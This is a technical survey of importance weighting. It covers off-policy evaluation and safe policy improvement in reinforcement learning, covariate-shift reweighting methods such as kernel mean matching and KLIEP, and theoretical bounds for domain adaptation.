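### Judging a policy by another policy's runs

Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's return from runs of a different policy. It gives each logged run of $T$ steps its importance weight, the product of action-probability ratios:

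$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The average of $wR$ over the logged runs, where $R$ is now the return of a run, is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's expected return. The engineer needs to know the old policy's action probabilities.

Suppose the old policy tosses a coin to choose between two actions at each of ten steps, and an engineer wants to evaluate one fixed sequence of ten actions. A logged run follows that sequence with probability 1 in 1,024. If it does, its weight is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, and otherwise its weight is zero. Out of 5,000 logged runs, only about five would match the sequence and contribute to the estimate. If every matching run returned 0.5, the estimate would be 0.31 with three matches and 0.72 with seven.

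Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs would give 0.5 in both cases. This variant, weighted importance sampling, usually has much lower variance, but it is biased.

A smaller change is far easier to evaluate. If the new policy picks one of the two actions with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5 at every step, no weight exceeds $1.2^{10}$, or about 6.2. The 5,000 runs are then about as informative as 3,400 runs of the new policy.

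An estimate alone doesn't tell the engineer whether to trust it. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, therefore calculated a lower confidence bound. They rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1, and cut off each weighted return at a level $c$, so that $Y_i = \min(w_i R_i, c)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's expected return is at least

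$$\bar{Y} - \sqrt{\frac{2 s^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

where $\bar{Y}$ and $s^2$ are the average and variance of the $Y_i$ over $n$ runs. Truncation can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the truncated average is also a lower bound on the true one. It also keeps a few huge weights from making the last term enormous. The algorithm sets aside a twentieth of the data to choose $c$.

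If every run returned 0.5, 5,000 runs would give a 95% lower confidence bound of about 0.48 on the return of the modest change. For the fixed sequence, the lower bound would typically stay below zero until the log contained about 22,000 runs, even if the sequence always earned the maximum return of 1.

### A test that can refuse

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents an algorithm based on this bound. The user chooses a minimum performance, usually that of the current policy, and a permitted probability of error $\delta$. The algorithm returns either a new policy or "No Solution Found".

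Searching for a good policy and testing it on the same data would invalidate the test, because each policy compared is another chance for a bad one to pass by luck. Thomas and colleagues therefore use a fifth of the runs to choose a single candidate and keep the rest for one test. They look for a candidate with a high predicted return that is also predicted to pass the test.

With few runs, the search tends to find a candidate that looks excellent on the small share of the data used for the search and then fails the test. To prevent this, a second version mixes the candidate with the current policy, as in conservative policy iteration. It chooses the proportions by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the search data to check the result. In an equal mixture, an action with probability 0.4 under the current policy can only get a new probability between 0.2 and 0.7.

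The truncated bound makes no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution, and it is very cautious. Thomas and colleagues also tried two approximate tests. Student's t-test treats the average weighted return as normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples but doubtful when a few huge weights dominate. The bootstrap draws 2,000 new samples from the data with replacement and uses the spread of their averages to set the bound. Medical researchers often use it, but its error rate can also exceed $\delta$.

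They compared the strict bound, the t-test and the bootstrap on artificial data with a long upper tail, like that of weighted returns, allowing a 5% error rate. The strict bound never exceeded the true mean in 100,000 trials. The t-test's error rate was below 5% for small samples and approached 5% as the samples grew, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5% throughout. In a similar test in his thesis, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas (2015) found that the bootstrap's error rate was slightly above 5%.

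### Mountain Car and advertising

In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. With the strict bound, the algorithm produced a safe improvement from 900 runs, or from 400 with cross-validation. With 50 runs, it never changed the policy. The bootstrap needed the least data, and all three tests led to an optimal policy with 5,000 runs.

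Thomas and colleagues also ran the algorithm repeatedly, using each improved policy to collect data for the next. With 200 runs and the approximate tests, this reached an average return of between 0.7 and 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.6 for a single large batch. A better policy spends more time doing useful things, so its runs provide more information about policies that are better still. To make one change with its guarantee intact, conservative policy iteration would have needed more runs than their whole grid-world experiment used.

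The repeated version wrongly approved a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases on Mountain Car, against the 5% allowed, and never in the other two problems. These rates are encouraging but don't follow from the theorem. To save data, the version used in these experiments reuses old test runs, which have already influenced the choice of later candidates, so its strict guarantee lasts only until the first change of policy.

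The advertising problem was to choose which advertisement to show each visitor to a web page, using data from a Fortune 20 company. One example in Thomas's thesis used 100,000 recorded runs. The current policy's click-through rate was 4.32 per thousand. A new policy's rate was estimated at 4.84, with a 95% lower bound of 4.47, so the company could have switched with some confidence. The thesis gives the new policy's "true" rate as 4.96.

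The absence of errors in the advertising experiments is weaker evidence than it seems, because the published curves average only ten trials. Even if one trial in twenty went wrong, ten trials would more likely than not pass without an error.

### What "safe" leaves out

The 2015 paper wrongly bounded the probability of approving at least one bad policy in $k$ rounds at $2\delta$. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this to $k\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the chance of at least one error in ten rounds is therefore up to 50%, rather than 10%, and by twenty rounds the bound reaches 100% and is useless. He left open whether the tighter bound of $1-(1-\delta)^k$, about 40% for ten rounds, also holds.

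A user who wants at most a 5% chance of error over ten rounds can set $\delta$ to 0.005 in each. This loosens the bound only moderately, because the bound depends on $\delta$ through $\ln(2/\delta)$, which rises from 3.7 at $\delta = 0.05$ to 6.0 at $\delta = 0.005$.

Every round also relies on the environment staying the same. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees are only approximate if it changes, and say that companies often retrain advertising policies daily for this reason. A policy that passed the test on data from last year's visitors may do badly with this year's, and the test would not detect the problem.

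The larger limitation is what the test measures. A safe algorithm, in their sense, is unlikely to return a policy whose *average* performance is below the chosen minimum. It may well return one that is occasionally disastrous. The toy helicopter earns more on average by flying low than by staying high, so if the logged flights included enough descents, the low-flying policy would pass. The test would be working correctly, and the helicopter would still have a 63% chance of a wreck within 100 steps. (If the log contained no descents, the weighted estimate would be too low and the policy would probably fail. Missing data make this test more cautious.)

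One remedy is to test something other than the average return. Thomas and Learned-Miller published confidence bounds for CVaR in 2019. That year, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues also generalised the approach in *Science* as "Seldonian algorithms", named after an Isaac Asimov character. The user defines one or more undesirable behaviours and a permitted probability for each, and the algorithm returns a solution only if it passes a test for all of them. Their examples included predicting students' grades without bias against either sex, and adjusting insulin doses for simulated diabetes patients without making dangerously low blood sugar more common.

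These algorithms still assume that the data are genuine. Ozisik and Thomas showed in 2020 that some of them are extremely sensitive to even a few corrupted runs. The coin-tossing example suggests why, since one forged run that follows the fixed sequence and reports a return of 1 adds $1024/5000$, or about 0.2, to the estimate.

### Keeping the baseline where data are thin

A test of whole policies can reject a candidate that is excellent in most states because of uncertainty about a few. Working with a model instead, Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow proposed in 2016 to compare the candidate with the baseline under each plausible model, and maximise the smallest advantage:

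$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{M}\; \big(J_M(\pi) - J_M(\pi_{\text{base}})\big).$$

An ordinary robust MDP evaluates a candidate policy only by its own worst case. Suppose daily demand for a product will average somewhere between 50 and 100 units, the baseline policy earns 1 per unit, and the candidate earns 1.1. The candidate earns at least 5 more than the baseline at any demand in that range, but its worst case of 55 looks bad beside the baseline's expected 75 or so, even though the same low demand would cut the baseline's earnings to 50. The policy with the best worst-case improvement over the baseline can improve on it where the model is accurate and fall back on it elsewhere. Finding that policy is NP-hard, so Petrik and colleagues used an approximation.

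*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) made the fallback explicit and much easier to compute. Its algorithm, SPIBB, counts how often each action appears in the data for each state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy keeps the baseline's probability for that action. The new policy gives the remaining probability to the best action whose count reaches the threshold.

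For example, suppose the baseline chooses three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and there is too little data on the third. SPIBB leaves the third at 0.2 and gives 0.8 to whichever of the other two has the higher estimated value. A variant may lower the third action's probability but never raise it. The variant did better in experiments, although the theoretical guarantee is for the original.

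PI-SRL, García and Fernández's algorithm, similarly handed control to a baseline in unfamiliar states, but without a proof. SPIBB's guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge J(\pi_{\text{base}}) - \zeta,$$

so the new policy may be slightly worse, by up to $\zeta$. The method avoids products of ratios over long runs, because it needs enough examples of single steps and not of whole runs. In exchange, it needs a record of the full state. Thomas and colleagues' test remains valid when part of the state is hidden, as long as both policies act only on what the log records.

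The theorem's threshold makes this another guarantee that requires more data than most users have. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the amount needed for each state and action substantial, and presents SPIBB as a practical alternative to stricter robust methods. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) reduces the requirement by using known relations between transition probabilities. For example, if a robot's wheels slip equally often on every tile of a floor, data from one tile also count towards the others.

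### Learning from a fixed log

The same concern arises in offline reinforcement learning, where agents learn only from past data. Errors in the estimated values of rarely tried actions can spread because each update passes them to the estimates for earlier states. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes two common remedies. Some methods keep the policy close to the actions in the data, and others lower the estimated value of unfamiliar actions.

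Like SPIBB, both remedies favor what the data support, but they usually come without a statistical test, so the user gets a policy that is probably cautious but no estimate of the chance that it is worse than the current one. Strict tests still need a lot of data for long tasks. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) describes the 2015 method as unusable in areas such as robotics, where data are too scarce for tight bounds, and instead uses approximate bounds based on learned models.

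Tests are more practical for one-step decisions, such as whether to give a patient a treatment, because each weight is then a single ratio. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared a new method with two versions of Thomas and colleagues' method on simulated one-step decisions. The new method finds a group of policies that perform nearly as well as the best one on the search data. It changes the baseline's decision only for people on whom a chosen pair of these policies agree, then tests the resulting policy on separate data, as Thomas and colleagues did in 2015.

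Over more than 2,000 repetitions, the new method wrongly replaced the baseline at most 5% of the time, as intended. With 1,000 or more examples, it improved on the baseline more often than the older methods did, but with 500 or fewer, it did worse than testing the policy that looked best on the search data. Its test relies on a normal approximation, so in Thomas and colleagues' terms it is only "semi-safe", meaning safe except that it relies on a reasonable assumption that isn't exactly true.

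## Reweighting training data to match new inputs

The probability ratios used to estimate a new policy's return from old runs can also help adapt a predictor to new inputs. Suppose an engineer has labelled examples from the training distribution $p_0$ but only unlabelled inputs from the new distribution $p^*$. The engineer can multiply the error on each training example by the weight $w(x) = p^*(x)/p_0(x)$ and train the model to minimize the average weighted error. Under covariate shift, this average is an unbiased estimate of a fixed model's error on the new inputs. However, the engineer has to estimate the weights, and a few very large ones can outweigh all the rest.

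### From volunteers to weighted likelihood

Economists already knew one form of the problem as sample selection bias, the subject of a 1979 paper by James Heckman. *Sample Selection Bias Correction* gives the example of a classifier that learns to detect a disease from people who volunteer for testing, who are probably at higher risk than the general population. Suppose half of people over 60 volunteer, but only 5% of younger people do. Each older volunteer then represents two people and each younger one represents 20, so weights of 2 and 20 restore the population's mix of ages. Zadrozny's 2004 paper on classifiers under selection bias used weights of this kind, the inverse of the probability of selection.

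This correction fails if selection depends on something missing from the data. If people volunteer because of symptoms that nobody recorded, volunteers are sicker than other people of the same age, and weighting by age cannot correct for that.

Shimodaira (2000) developed the theory for covariate shift in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. The 2009 book edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues includes work by Shimodaira and by the inventors of several ways to estimate the weights.

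### A straight line fitted to a curve

Maximum likelihood, a standard way to fit a model, chooses the parameters $\theta$ that make the observed outputs most probable. Shimodaira's weighted version maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)^{\lambda} \log p(y_i \mid x_i; \theta),$$

where the exponent $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary maximum likelihood, and at $\lambda = 1$ each example has its full weight.

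If some value of $\theta$ gives the true rule, weighting is unnecessary. In *Lecture 3*, Tian (2024) gives a short argument for this and credits the analysis to Shimodaira. At any single input, the true $\theta$ has the highest expected log-likelihood, so it is best on average under every distribution of inputs. The unweighted fit therefore converges to the true $\theta$ whatever the distribution of the training inputs. The weighted fit also converges to it, but with higher variance, because it depends more on the noise in a few heavily weighted outputs. Shimodaira proved that for large samples, no choice of weights gives a lower variance than the unweighted fit.

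Weighting can help when no value of $\theta$ gives the true rule. Huang, Smola and colleagues (2006), in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, reused an example of Shimodaira's in which a straight line approximates the curve $y = x^3 - x$. The training inputs have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and the new inputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. With unlimited data, the unweighted fit is the line $0.5x - 0.25$, which slopes upwards. But the curve slopes downwards around 0, where most of the new inputs lie, and the fully weighted fit converges to the best line for them, $-0.73x$.

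The mean squared distance from the curve on the new inputs is 0.20 for the unweighted line and 0.004 for the weighted one. On the training inputs, the weighted line is worse, at 0.89 against 0.38 for the unweighted line. A straight line can't follow the whole curve, so the weights determine where it fits well.

With a small sample, full weighting may still be a poor choice because the fit varies a lot from sample to sample, even though it converges to the right line as the sample grows. The unweighted fit varies less but converges to the wrong line. Raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1 reduces the variance of the fully weighted fit but adds some bias.

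### Estimating the weights without the densities

The weights can be computed by estimating $p^*$ and $p_0$ separately and dividing, but small errors in $p_0$ have large effects where it is close to zero. If the true densities at some input are $p^* = 0.2$ and $p_0 = 0.01$, the weight should be 20, but estimating $p_0$ as 0.005 raises it to 40. Standard density estimates also need exponentially more data as the number of input variables grows. Researchers therefore looked for ways to estimate the ratio directly.

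Kernel mean matching, the method that Huang and colleagues introduced, chooses weights $\beta_i$ that make the weighted training inputs resemble the new ones on average. It minimises

$$\Big\| \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \beta_i \Phi(x_i) - \frac{1}{n'}\sum_{j} \Phi(x'_j) \Big\|^2,$$

where $x_i$ are the $n$ training inputs, $x'_j$ are the $n'$ new ones and $\Phi(x)$ is a list of features of $x$. In the speech example, where 10% of recordings are noisy in training and 50% in use, the only feature needed is whether a recording is noisy. Matching its average gives noisy recordings a weight of 5 and clean ones 0.56, as before. For richer inputs, a Gaussian kernel provides an infinite list of features without the need to calculate them one by one. Only the true ratio matches the averages of all of them, given unlimited data. Huang and colleagues warned that convergence is very slow if the ratio can be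 large.

Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, argued that kernel mean matching is hard to tune because it gives weights only at the training inputs, which leaves no simple way to check a kernel width on held-out inputs. Their method, KLIEP, learns a weight function $\hat{w}(x)$, a sum of Gaussian bumps centred on some of the new inputs. KLIEP maximises the average of $\log \hat{w}$ over the new inputs while keeping the average of $\hat{w}$ over the training inputs at 1. Because of this constraint, $\hat{w}$ can be large elsewhere only if it is small where training inputs are common. KLIEP chooses the width of the bumps by testing the function on held-out new inputs, which requires no labels.

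A third approach trains a classifier to tell the two samples apart. If $n_0$ training inputs and $n_*$ new inputs go into one pool, Bayes' theorem gives

$$w(x) = \frac{n_0}{n_*} \times \frac{P(\text{new} \mid x)}{P(\text{training} \mid x)}.$$

With 1,000 recordings of each kind, the pool contains 100 noisy recordings from training and 500 from use. A good classifier therefore gives odds of 5 to 1 that a noisy recording is new, which matches the correct weight of 5. In *Discriminative Learning for Differing Training and Test Distributions* (2007), Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer combined this step with training the final classifier in a single optimisation problem. They published a longer account in *Discriminative Learning Under Covariate Shift* (2009).

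Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues compared the methods on nine benchmark datasets. In each of 100 trials, they used 100 training examples and 500 test examples, and chose the test examples mostly from cases where one feature was high. The table gives the average test error relative to the error from training without weights.

| How the weights were estimated | Relative error |
|---|---|
| KLIEP | 0.95 |
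| Kernel mean matching, best of three kernel widths | 0.98 |
| Kernel mean matching, worst of three kernel widths | 1.20 |
| Classifier | 1.07 |
| Two density estimates, divided | 1.07 |

A gain of 5% is small, and three of the five rows are worse than no weighting. The classifier had the lowest error on one dataset (0.90), but its relative error was 1.38 on two others. The shift was also mild. If the chosen feature were evenly spread, no true weight would exceed 1.5, so the weights had little to correct. The researchers deliberately used a small model because weighting has no advantage when a model is flexible enough.

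Huang and colleagues reported larger gains. Kernel mean matching was the most accurate method in 13 of their 23 experiments, and they write that it always improved on unweighted training. On a breast cancer dataset, it reduced the error rate from 5% to 3.3%. However, these experiments used training samples they had deliberately biased, often strongly.

### Validation data that are also out of date

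Engineers usually choose between models by cross-validation. Under covariate shift, the held-back examples come from the old distribution too, so this favours models that suit the old inputs. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, multiplied each held-back error by the example's weight. If $\hat{f}$ is the model trained without the example $(x, y)$ and $\ell$ is its error, then

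$$\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[w(x)\,\ell(\hat{f}(x), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{p^*}\big[\ell(\hat{f}(x), y)\big].$$

The weighted score is therefore an unbiased estimate of the error of a model trained on one fewer example. This holds for any model, training method or measure of error. The proof assumes that the weights are known and finite.

In one test, they fitted a straight line to 150 noisy points from a wave-shaped curve, with training inputs centred on 1 and new inputs centred on 2. They used cross-validation to choose the exponent $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average test error was 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.077 with the weighted version. The weighted result was close to the 0.069 that the best exponent in hindsight would have given. Noise in the outputs accounts for 0.0625 of each figure.

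The results on real data were less clear. A brain–computer interface uses electrical signals from the scalp to predict which movement a person is preparing to make, and the signals drift between sessions. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller tried the method on 14 recordings from five people, using unlabelled signals from the first half of each new session to estimate the weights. Weighting did better than the usual unweighted classifier on five recordings, worse on one and the same on eight. The biggest improvement, from 22.5% errors to 17.5%, was measured on only 30 test trials.

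Weighted cross-validation also can't be used to choose the method that estimates the weights, because computing its scores requires those weights. The 2008 paper by Sugiyama and colleagues adds that weighted cross-validation scores vary more than ordinary ones, so the choice of model can be unstable.

### How fast the weights get out of hand

The variance of the weights can be calculated exactly for normal distributions. Suppose a single input has distribution $N(0,1)$ in training and $N(m,1)$ in use. The weight is $w(x) = e^{mx - m^2/2}$, and its mean square over the training data is

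$$\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[w^2] = \int e^{2mx - m^2}\, \frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, dx = e^{m^2}.$$

$\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ is 2.7 for $m = 1$, 55 for $m = 2$ and 8,103 for $m = 3$. If errors are about equally large everywhere, $n$ weighted examples are roughly as informative as $n/\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ examples from the new distribution. At $m = 3$, a million training examples are therefore about as informative as 123 examples from the new distribution.

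This happens because very few training inputs fall where many of the new inputs do. At $m = 3$, half of the new inputs are above 3, but only one training input in 740 is. A sample of 100 training examples has an 87% chance of containing no inputs above 3, in which case it can't be used to measure the model's performance on half of the new inputs.

A model with many inputs can have this problem even if none of them changes much. The mean squared weights for independent inputs multiply, just as ratios multiply over the steps of a long run. With 40 inputs, each shifted by 0.5, the mean squared weight is $e^{40 \times 0.25} = e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

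A change in spread can be worse than a change in the mean. If the new distribution is $N(0,v)$, the mean squared weight is $1/\sqrt{v(2-v)}$. This is only 1.15 for $v = 1.5$ but infinite for $v \ge 2$, because the squared weights then grow at least as fast as the density of the training inputs falls.

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, showed that the mean squared weight also determines how well a weighted learner can generalise. For a model fixed in advance, errors between 0 and 1 and known weights of at most $M$, they proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

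$$R \;\le\; \hat{R}_w + \frac{2M\ln(1/\delta)}{3n} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[w^2]\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $R$ is the error on the new distribution and $\hat{R}_w$ is the weighted error on the $n$ training examples. With $\delta = 0.05$, the last term falls to 0.1 after about 600 examples if there is no shift, and after about 33,000 if the mean squared weight is 55.

A lower bound shows that this isn't just due to a loose proof. Under mild conditions, there is a fixed chance that the weighted error of some model is off by at least $\sqrt{(\mathbb{E}[w^2]-1)/4n}$. If the weights are unbounded but have a finite mean square, Cortes and colleagues still proved a guarantee, but its error term shrinks as $n^{-3/8}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes about 6.3 times as much data instead of four times.

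Their experiment fits the calculation for normal distributions. Points came from mixtures of two normal distributions, and the learner had to separate those inside a circle from those outside. Weighted learning succeeded quickly when the training data had 0.75 times the standard deviation of the new data, which made the new variance 1.8 times the training variance, just under the limit of 2. When the training data had only 0.3 times the standard deviation, the new variance was 11 times the training variance, and the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 examples.

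Many users cap the largest weights. In this experiment, capping made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of the weights, and then it made the results worse. Large weights can be correct, in which case they mark the examples most like the new data. Cortes and colleagues got better results by sorting the weights into groups and giving each example its group's average weight.

### What unlabelled inputs can't show

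Unlabelled inputs can show that the inputs have changed, and whether some lie far from all the training data, but not whether the rule linking input to output has stayed the same. Cortes and colleagues mention lenders, who learn about defaults only from customers they gave credit to. If loan officers also turned people down after interviews that left no record, the accepted applicants would be safer than rejected ones with identical files. Even with perfect weights, a lender would then underestimate the risk of lending to everyone. More unlabelled applications wouldn't reveal the mistake, but granting a few loans at random would.

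An engineer also can't tell from unlabelled data whether the model is flexible enough. In the example of the line and the curve, whether weights are needed depends on the curve's shape around the new inputs, which the engineer can't check with few labels there.

Huang and colleagues found that their method often worked even when they broke its main assumption by selecting training examples according to their labels. This can happen when the inputs almost determine the label, as they seem to in the breast cancer data, because $p(y \mid x)$ then stays close to 0 or 1 and the selection hardly changes it. The lender can't rely on this, because two applicants with the same file can behave very differently.

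### Weights that fade during training

Shimodaira's argument for weighting concerns models too simple to fit the data everywhere. Deep neural networks can usually classify every training example correctly, so they don't have to trade accuracy on some examples for accuracy on others. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested whether weights still matter for such networks.

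In one experiment, networks learned to tell 5,000 pictures of cats from 5,000 of dogs, with one class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weighting changed how many test pictures were classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weightings gave results indistinguishable from unweighted training. Networks trained with 17 different weightings agreed on 82% of the test pictures on average, about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point (78%).

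A classifier with one input shows how this can happen. Suppose its score is $ax + b$, the nearest positive example is at $x = 1$ and the nearest negative one is at $x = -1$. The loss is $e^{-\text{score}}$ on the positive example and $e^{\text{score}}$ on the negative one, and the positive example has a weight of 256. For a given $a$, the best $b$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 256 \approx 2.8$, which puts the boundary between the classes at $-2.8/a$. At $a = 3$ the boundary is at −0.92, close to the negative example. But once every example is on the right side, training can always reduce the loss by making $a$ larger. At $a = 30$ the boundary is at −0.09, and as $a$ grows further it approaches the midpoint, where it would have been without weights.

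This also suggests why L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the weighting's effect in Byrd and Lipton's tests, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and has no such penalty, did not. But with L2 regularisation, the strength of the weighting depends on the size of the penalty, which they saw no principled way to choose. Discarding examples from one class changed the predictions, unlike reducing their weight.

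Byrd and Lipton showed this only for examples weighted by class, as for label shift, and not by input, although the mechanism should apply to any fixed weights. When they adapted the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, the most extreme weights took over 100 passes through the training data to lose their influence, while users typically stop after three or four. A user who stops that early may get some benefit from weights, but the benefit depends on when training stops.

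Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) formally explained the fading effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. A small project, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), repeated several of the experiments with consistent results. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes other work in which the network learns the weights of its training examples instead of taking them from a density ratio.

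### The case for leaving the weights out

Shimodaira compared unweighted maximum likelihood only with weighted fits, and only for very large samples. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) removed both restrictions in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*. They proved that if the model family contains the truth and there is enough data, no method can beat unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor in the worst case, even if the density ratio is unbounded.

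In their formula for linear regression, the extra error from having only $n$ examples is proportional to $(d + \|\alpha\|^2)/n$, where the $d$ inputs are independent with variance 1 and their means shift by a vector $\alpha$. With 40 inputs each shifted by 0.5, this is $50/n$, compared with $40/n$ for no shift, so an unweighted fit needs 25% more data to make up for the shift. By Shimodaira's variance formula, the fully weighted fit gives about $940{,}000/n$, so it would need nearly 19,000 times as many examples as the unweighted fit to reach the same accuracy.

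Ge and colleagues argue that today's large models are expressive enough to come close to representing the true relationship between inputs and outputs. That may be right, but their theorem also assumes that the training loss has a single minimum, or something close to it, and neural networks don't satisfy this. A network that fits every training example may also be wrong in regions where it had no examples. Ge and colleagues also show that when the model family doesn't contain the true relationship, the unweighted fit can converge to the wrong answer, and weighting is the best possible method in some cases. They cite a 2023 result by Ma and colleagues that, for a very flexible class of functions, unweighted fitting is provably not the best method and weighted fitting with capped weights is.

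### Recent attempts to control the weights

Work published in 2026 mostly tries to reduce the variance of weighting while keeping its benefit. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) averages over fits with different values of Shimodaira's exponent instead of choosing one. The best value depends on the severity of the shift, the noise, the accuracy of the estimated weights and how wrong the model is, and a user knows none of these. For a shift from $N(0,1)$ to $N(3,1)$, an exponent of 0.5 reduces the mean squared weight from 8,103 to 9.5 (after rescaling the weights to average 1). But these are exactly the weights for a shift to $N(1.5,1)$, so the model fits a region only halfway to the new data.

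If the old and new distributions are far apart, even estimating the weights is hard. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes an earlier remedy, telescoping estimation, which multiplies the ratios between a series of intermediate distributions. It can split a shift of 3 into three shifts of 1, each with a mean squared weight of only 2.7. These weights are easier to estimate, but their product is still the original weight, which has a mean square of 8,103.

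*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) points out that much of the theory assumes either that the density ratio has an upper limit or that the user knows the ratio exactly. Even a small shift in the mean of a normal distribution produces a ratio with no upper limit. KLIEP's convergence proof also assumed a limit, although Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues tested the method on such a shift. The 2026 paper estimates unbounded ratios and uses them to weight the training data.

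*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) bases its weights on a latent space, a set of learned features that are usually far fewer than the original inputs. If only four of the 40 shifted inputs affect the output, weights based on those four have a mean square of 2.7 instead of 22,000. But if the learned features omit a shifted input that affects the output, the relationship between the remaining features and the output can change, and even exact weights no longer correct the error.

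## What can be guaranteed when the new data have no labels

Reweighting assumes covariate shift, which unlabelled data can't confirm. Researchers in domain adaptation therefore asked what they could prove about a predictor's error without that assumption. They call the setting with labelled data the source and the setting without labels the target. For example, a spam filter might learn from users who have marked their spam (the source) and serve a new user who has marked nothing (the target).

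### A bound with three terms

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered a fixed class of candidate rules, such as all spam filters that add up a score for each word. For every rule $h$ in the class, they proved that

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d(S,T) + \lambda.$$

Here $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ are the rule's error rates on the source and the target. The divergence $d(S,T)$ measures how much the source and target inputs differ in ways that matter to this class of rules. It is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of rules in the class, between the share of source inputs on which the two rules disagree and the share of target inputs on which they disagree. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in the class can reach.

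Suppose a filter gets 5% of the source mail wrong. For any two filters in the class, the rate at which they disagree differs by at most 10 percentage points between the source mail and the new user's mail, so half the divergence is at most 0.1. The filter with the lowest combined error gets 2% of the source mail and 3% of the new user's mail wrong, so $\lambda$ is 0.05. The first filter's error rate on the new user's mail is then at most 5% + 10% + 5% = 20%.

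The proof compares $h$ with the best joint rule $h^*$. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on the target at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d(S,T)$ more often than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at most $\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$ of the time. Adding these up gives the bound. *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) extended this kind of result to other measures of error, such as those used for predicting numbers.

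### Estimating the divergence with a classifier

A simpler version of the bound had appeared in 2007, when Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, also showed how to estimate a divergence without labels. An engineer mixes equal numbers of source and target inputs and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If the best classifier in the class has error rate $e$, the estimate is

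$$\hat{d} = 2(1 - 2e).$$

A classifier that can only guess has $e = 0.5$, which gives a divergence of 0. A perfect one gives the maximum of 2.

They tested the idea on a program that labels each word with its part of speech. The program learned from 100 sentences of the *Wall Street Journal* and then labeled biomedical abstracts. They compared three ways of representing each word and its context.

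| Description of the words | Training loss | Estimated divergence | Error on biomedical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.80 | 25.3% |
| Random mixtures of the features | 0.254 | 0.22 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.070 | 0.21 | 21.6% |

With the original features, a classifier could tell financial from biomedical text with an error rate of only about 5%. Random mixtures of these features hid the difference between the two kinds of text, but also much of the grammar. Structural correspondence learning describes each feature by how often it occurs alongside features that are common in both kinds of text. It kept both the training loss and the divergence between the two kinds of text low, and had the lowest error.

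However, the estimate can be too low, because finding the best separating classifier is computationally hard and a worse classifier makes the two settings look more alike than they are. The 2010 bound also uses a divergence over pairs of rules, which is at least as large as the one estimated this way. Even so, when Ben-David and colleagues used book or DVD reviews to train a classifier for clothing reviews, the estimated divergence alone was well above one half. The resulting bound did not guarantee better accuracy than guessing, although its shape helped them choose how to combine source and target data.

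### The term that needs target labels

An engineer can measure the source error and estimate the divergence, but $\lambda$ includes a target error, and measuring that requires target labels. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough target labels to estimate $\lambda$ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. In their work on product reviews, they treated $\lambda$ as negligible because a filter that counts positive and negative words should work for any product.

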